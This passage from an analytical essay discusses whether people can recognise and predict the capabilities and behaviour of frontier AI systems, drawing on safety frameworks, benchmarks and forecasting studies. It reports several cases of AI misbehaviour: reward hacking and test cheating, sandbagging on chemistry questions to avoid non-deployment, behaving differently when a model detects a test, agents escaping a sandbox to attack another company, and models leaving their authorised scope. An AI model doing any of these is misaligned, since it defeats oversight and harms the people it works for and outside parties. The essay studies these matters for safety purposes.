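The first is to set capability thresholds. Leading companies have adopted frontier safety policies, protocols for keeping their models' risks at an acceptable level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies and traces the idea to 2023. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce new ones. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model at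 either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

A threshold is useful only if someone can recognise that a model has crossed it. This is easier than recognising general intelligence, because the framework tracks a few specific abilities, including cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An examiner can ask a model to break into a test network and see whether it succeeds. The company can also act before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have Critical cyber capability, and that possibility was enough to bring them under the strictest controls, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But a model could deliberately underperform on tests and be rated below a threshold it has crossed. The framework calls this sandbagging and lists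 it as a subject for research.

The second approach is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible, and says the argument should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. Such a bound is a prediction of how often something will happen, so a safety case depends on predicting behaviour, though not exact actions.

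OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague outside the team that wrote the case must look for flaws in it and write a dissent, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run.

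### If behaviour is the harder thing to know

Suppose companies could measure intelligence well but couldn't predict behaviour. They could still use a threshold to decide when to stop, but they couldn't show that it was safe to continue.

A proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist shows how this might happen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower values being better. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which is an average of the same kind of score that Solomonoff used for his predictor. Like Legg's work on prediction, the proposal treats skill at prediction as a large part of intelligence.

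The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4, which could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning, scored about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects more to appear between 0.7 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. So even if the score measures intelligence well, it doesn't predict what the next model will do.

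The score is also an imperfect measure, and Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's list of its weaknesses. Companies use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without changing its score. The data also contains an unknown amount of randomness that no model can predict, which sets a floor on the score. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger jumps in intelligence, so small measurement errors will matter more. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) still considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among others, which seems fair.

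OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a week after Pachocki's essay, proposes limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. It argues that we might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond our understanding. But its proposed criteria for passing the first threshold are based on monitorability, how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's chief executive also expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress first, and the question of how much smarter than people AI should be to come later, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

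Monitoring partly replaces prediction because it can catch bad behaviour that nobody foresaw, but it has to be fast enough to limit the harm. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. B returns a dose every minute, so it could return up to 30 bad doses before such an alert.

### If intelligence is the harder thing to know

If companies could predict how a system of known ability would behave, but couldn't tell how able a new system was, many safety cases would rest on a premise about the system's ability that nobody could check.

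OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes judging whether the combined protections are sufficient "for the model's capabilities and access". OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environment. If they try as hard as they can and fail, this is good evidence that the environment can hold those models. It is weaker evidence about a successor, and the more the successor's abilities exceed theirs, the weaker it is. OpenAI says that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

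Evidence from tests has a similar problem, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines tell developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set levels of recognition that block a run. The safety case then depends on a capability threshold. If nobody can measure this ability reliably, the test results could stop being evidence of how the model behaves in real use without the case looking any weaker.

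An argument that doesn't depend on the system's abilities is safer. If the engineer can't tell how intelligent B is, she can install a dosing pump that is too small to deliver a harmful amount of chlorine at the plant's lowest flow. B can't make the pump bigger, however intelligent it is. But when the river floods and the water needs much more chlorine than usual, the pump may not deliver enough.

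## Evidence from current AI systems

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of machine intelligence, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same test, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all of the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses, which are programs that show the model the game and pass on its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

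The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points higher than the same model's score with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, which otherwise scores 30.16%.

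Some news reports, including one by TNW, as it admits, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large difference. So it is easy to recognise that Astra is better than Sol at these games, but much harder to say how good either is. A low score is also weak evidence that a system lacks an ability, because someone may later connect it to a better harness. The engineer who tests B alone has tested a different system from the one the plant will run if a colleague then gives B somewhere to keep notes.

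### What would count as general intelligence

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and it measures efficiency by counting actions. About 500 members of the public tried the ARC-AGI-3 games before launch. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even when they won.

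ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn to do, and it had said in advance that a perfect score would not be proof. The definition also leaves open how to measure efficiency. Astra is more efficient than people in moves but less efficient in money. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried and $5 for each one they finished.

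The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* instead describes AGI as a level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. A system that could already do most jobs but never learned a new one would meet this definition and fail ARC Prize's. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching a well-educated adult across ten areas of ability, including long-term memory. They gave GPT-5 a little under 60%, and it did worst on long-term memory. In their view, a harness that helps a model keep track of what it has done may hide one of the weaknesses the definition is meant to expose.

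People disagree about Astra because they differ on which abilities count and how much outside help to allow. Undecidability isn't the cause, since none of these definitions requires competence on questions of every length. More testing could show whether Astra meets a given definition, but it would not settle this disagreement.

The Indian Express also mentions that some people treat recursive self-improvement as a key sign of AGI. This test would suit the engineer better than a score on games, since she is worried about programs that can build their own successors unaided. But it requires measuring how much an AI contributes to building the next one, which is also difficult.

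### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability in human working time. It gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that this measurement went wrong with Sol in June 2026 because the model often cheated, either by exploiting a bug in the test or by using a method the task had ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

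METR (2026) got three very different results, depending on how it counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

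Each treatment has a flaw. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may underestimate the model. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding hidden source code is itself an ability that matters for security. Leaving them out removes most of the evidence about long tasks, because METR had no other data on several of those tasks.

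METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement was probably sound for Sol. But arguing from the trend assumes that a new model will roughly follow it, so the argument is least reliable when a model is suddenly much better than its predecessors. People worried about recursive self-improvement most want to detect that kind of jump.

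Time horizons are hard to measure even without cheating. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had only guessed how long a person would take. The speed of progress is also harder to forecast than its general direction. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too low.

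In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published updated measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The measurements include longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

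METR's staff could mark those designs because they are still better than the models at designing tests. If a future model were better at this than they are, they would have the problem Yampolskiy described, of judging work above their own level. The evidence so far therefore doesn't show how well people will recognise ability greater than their own on tasks with no answer key.

### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

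Anthropic has tried to measure its progress towards automated research with an index of who leads the work. Using ratings made by its own models, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Yet it had found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

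There is no contradiction here, because the share of work that an AI leads and the speed of the whole company are different quantities. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half as slow as before. The whole job then takes 54% of the time it used to, so the company is less than twice as fast. This may also be why Anthropic's employees, in informal polls, said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while nobody has measured anything like a twelvefold speed-up for the company. (METR considers the polls very weak evidence in any case.)

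METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and in November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

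The estimate depends on the method and on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, and is 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an earlier figure of 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model was lower because it left out newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

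A more basic problem with such rates is that a test can rank models correctly without its points being equal steps in ability. If going from 150 to 160 on the index takes a larger gain in ability than going from 140 to 150, a steady rise in the score would mean that ability was accelerating. Nobody has an independent measure of ability to check whether the steps are equal.

METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Even people who saw the evidence were unsure how to interpret it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder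 of Anthropic, who agrees that AI is speeding up research but finds it "hard to say exactly how much".

This uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic uses an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa writes that Anthropic, in the private version of its report, estimated the speed-up at just below a factor of two and considered a higher figure plausible. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

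Even with complete access to its own systems and months of records, the company couldn't say with confidence which side of the threshold it was on. This is good evidence that recognition is hard in practice. A better measurement would not necessarily make the models safe to run, because none of these figures describes what the models will do.

The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Researchers said that most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came from people.

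Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data of this kind that test results greatly overstate the length of task AI systems can handle in real research. He has a point, because automatically marked tests favour tidy tasks. But OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved. If researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

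### Models that notice the test

Models can often tell a test from real use. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of its real conversations as tests. For traditional tests such as SWE-Bench, the figure was almost 100%. OpenAI's alignment researchers write that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

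In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the training reduced how often OpenAI's o3 did this from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, and models broke fewer rules when they believed they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests, and that part would not carry over to real use.

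That makes behaviour harder to predict. A model can also make its ability harder to recognise by underperforming on purpose. In one of the same experiments, o3 came across a document saying that a model with a high score in chemistry would not be deployed. In its written reasoning, it then decided to get some of the chemistry questions wrong for that reason. A timed program that returns blanks to every short question and good answers to longer ones had shown that this is possible in theory, and o3 did something similar in practice.

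The researchers caught this because they could read the reasoning. METR makes a related argument about Sol, whose misbehaviour was fairly obvious. OpenAI had noticed it and told METR, which METR found reassuring because more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light in the same way. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could therefore mean that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour, and researchers can't tell which from behaviour alone.

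### Forecasting rare behaviour

A company might test a model on a few thousand questions before release and then receive billions from users. A harmful answer that never appeared in testing may then appear every day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such answers from the small test sample.

A language model asked the same question repeatedly gives different answers, some more likely than others. Jones and colleagues therefore measure the probability that each test question will produce a harmful answer, even if none turned up. For a specific answer, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities across the test questions grows as they add more questions.

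In an illustrative example, the most dangerous of 100 questions produces the harmful answer once in 10^8 attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 questions produces it once in 10^4. Increasing the number of questions tenfold halves the exponent from 8 to 4. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 questions will produce the harmful answer once in 10^2 attempts, and the most dangerous of 100,000 once in 10. The general method converts each question's probability p of producing the harmful answer into the score −log(−log p), fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of questions, and extends the line.

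Researchers used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a company could still use such a forecast to distinguish a problem expected once a year from one expected every hour.

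The method assumes that real questions resemble the test questions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that this assumption can be fragile, because innocently rewording a question may change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also show that a single answer reveals little. They put 313 harmful requests to the model Llama-3.1-8B, and its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of them, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

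Taking 10,000 samples for every request requires a lot of computation, so researchers use a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make a second version that often gives harmful answers, sample from that version, and then correct for the change. Suppose half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those harmful answers. The original's rate of harmful answers is then a half divided by 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling gave the same estimates as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

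### Forecasting the next model

Both of those methods predict a model's behaviour from tests on that model. A company about to replace one model with another also wants to know what will change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took users' conversations with the old model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write one. They then counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use.

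This is close to what the engineer could do by running B on A's old sensor readings. It also avoids most of the clues that reveal a test. The Daily Pac reports that GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with its actual behaviour, and did the same for earlier models. Where the rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases. In the cases that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

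The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", a way of earning a high score in training that the designers hadn't intended. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

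The researchers also preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model. The results did not support it. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so the no-change forecast was already accurate there. The simulation was better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed substantially. The study is less informative about recursive self-improvement than it first appears, because it tested the method on successors fairly similar to their predecessors.

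All three studies are evidence against the strong form of the prediction limit. Nobody could have written out GPT-5.4's replies without running it, but people still made useful forecasts of how often it would misbehave. The forecasts are much less useful for an act that would be catastrophic even once. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for noticing a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 cases in 100,000 conversations. Misbehaviour that happens once in a million conversations would be well below that threshold, but it would still happen a thousand times a day in a service that handles a billion conversations daily.

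### Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

If forecasts miss something, a company can still have another AI watch the model. It may use its older, weaker models as overseers because it trusts them more. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. They set language models against each other in four games and rated them on the Elo scale. The table gives the overseer's chance of success against an opponent 400 points higher in general ability.

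| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

In three of the games, oversight did little better than the 9% expected score of a chess player rated 400 points below their opponent.

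These figures already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Whether such steps help depends on the game. If neither side has an advantage when they are equally able, a single step across 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. Each of two 200-point steps succeeds 24% of the time, but both must succeed, which happens only 6% of the time. If the game favours the overseer by 400 points, a single step across the same gap succeeds half the time, while two steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. With four steps, the total falls to 52%.

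The results are mixed on whether more intelligent systems are harder to catch. In Debate and Wargames, stronger models did no better than weaker ones against the same overseer. In Backdoor Code, stronger models more often wrote a flaw that worked, but the working flaws were no harder to spot. The games are also artificial. Any escape is simulated, and Engels and colleagues say that people would often find the planted flaws obvious.

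The experiment is only indirect evidence about prediction, because an overseer reads a program or a transcript and doesn't have to predict it. It still gives reason to worry about chains of successors in which each program has to approve the next. The engineer's small proof checker avoids this problem.

### What OpenAI did and did not foresee

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had foreseen that the agents would attack computer systems, because the test required it, and had therefore put them in a sandbox, but it evidently had not foreseen that they would get out. By its own account, OpenAI found only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its agents were probably responsible.

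People had seen this kind of behaviour before. METR's report on Sol, published about two weeks before the attack, described a model that cheated on its tests and hid misbehaviour. It also mentioned incidents inside OpenAI in which the model tried to get round restrictions. But nobody had an estimate of how likely agents were to go beyond the systems they had permission to attack.

Such an estimate was possible. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes outside its authorised target. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so 48% of the time. That is frequent enough that a similar test before July would probably have given a warning. But somebody would have had to think of the test, and the idea came from the incident. The attack therefore shows only that OpenAI hadn't measured the right thing in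 time, not that the attack was impossible to predict.

GPT-6 Astra went outside its target in 0% of cases on the same test. As with the engineer's tests on past days, how reassuring this is depends on the number of attempts. After 100 attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could plausibly still be as high as 3%. The result also applies only to that model and the situations in the test.

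OpenAI had planned to release the next model in the series, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but Reuters reported in late September that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The earlier model's good result had not carried over, and OpenAI found this out by testing the new model before release. The failures in testing were reason enough to hold the model back, so OpenAI didn't have to know what it would do for any particular customer or whether it was generally intelligent.
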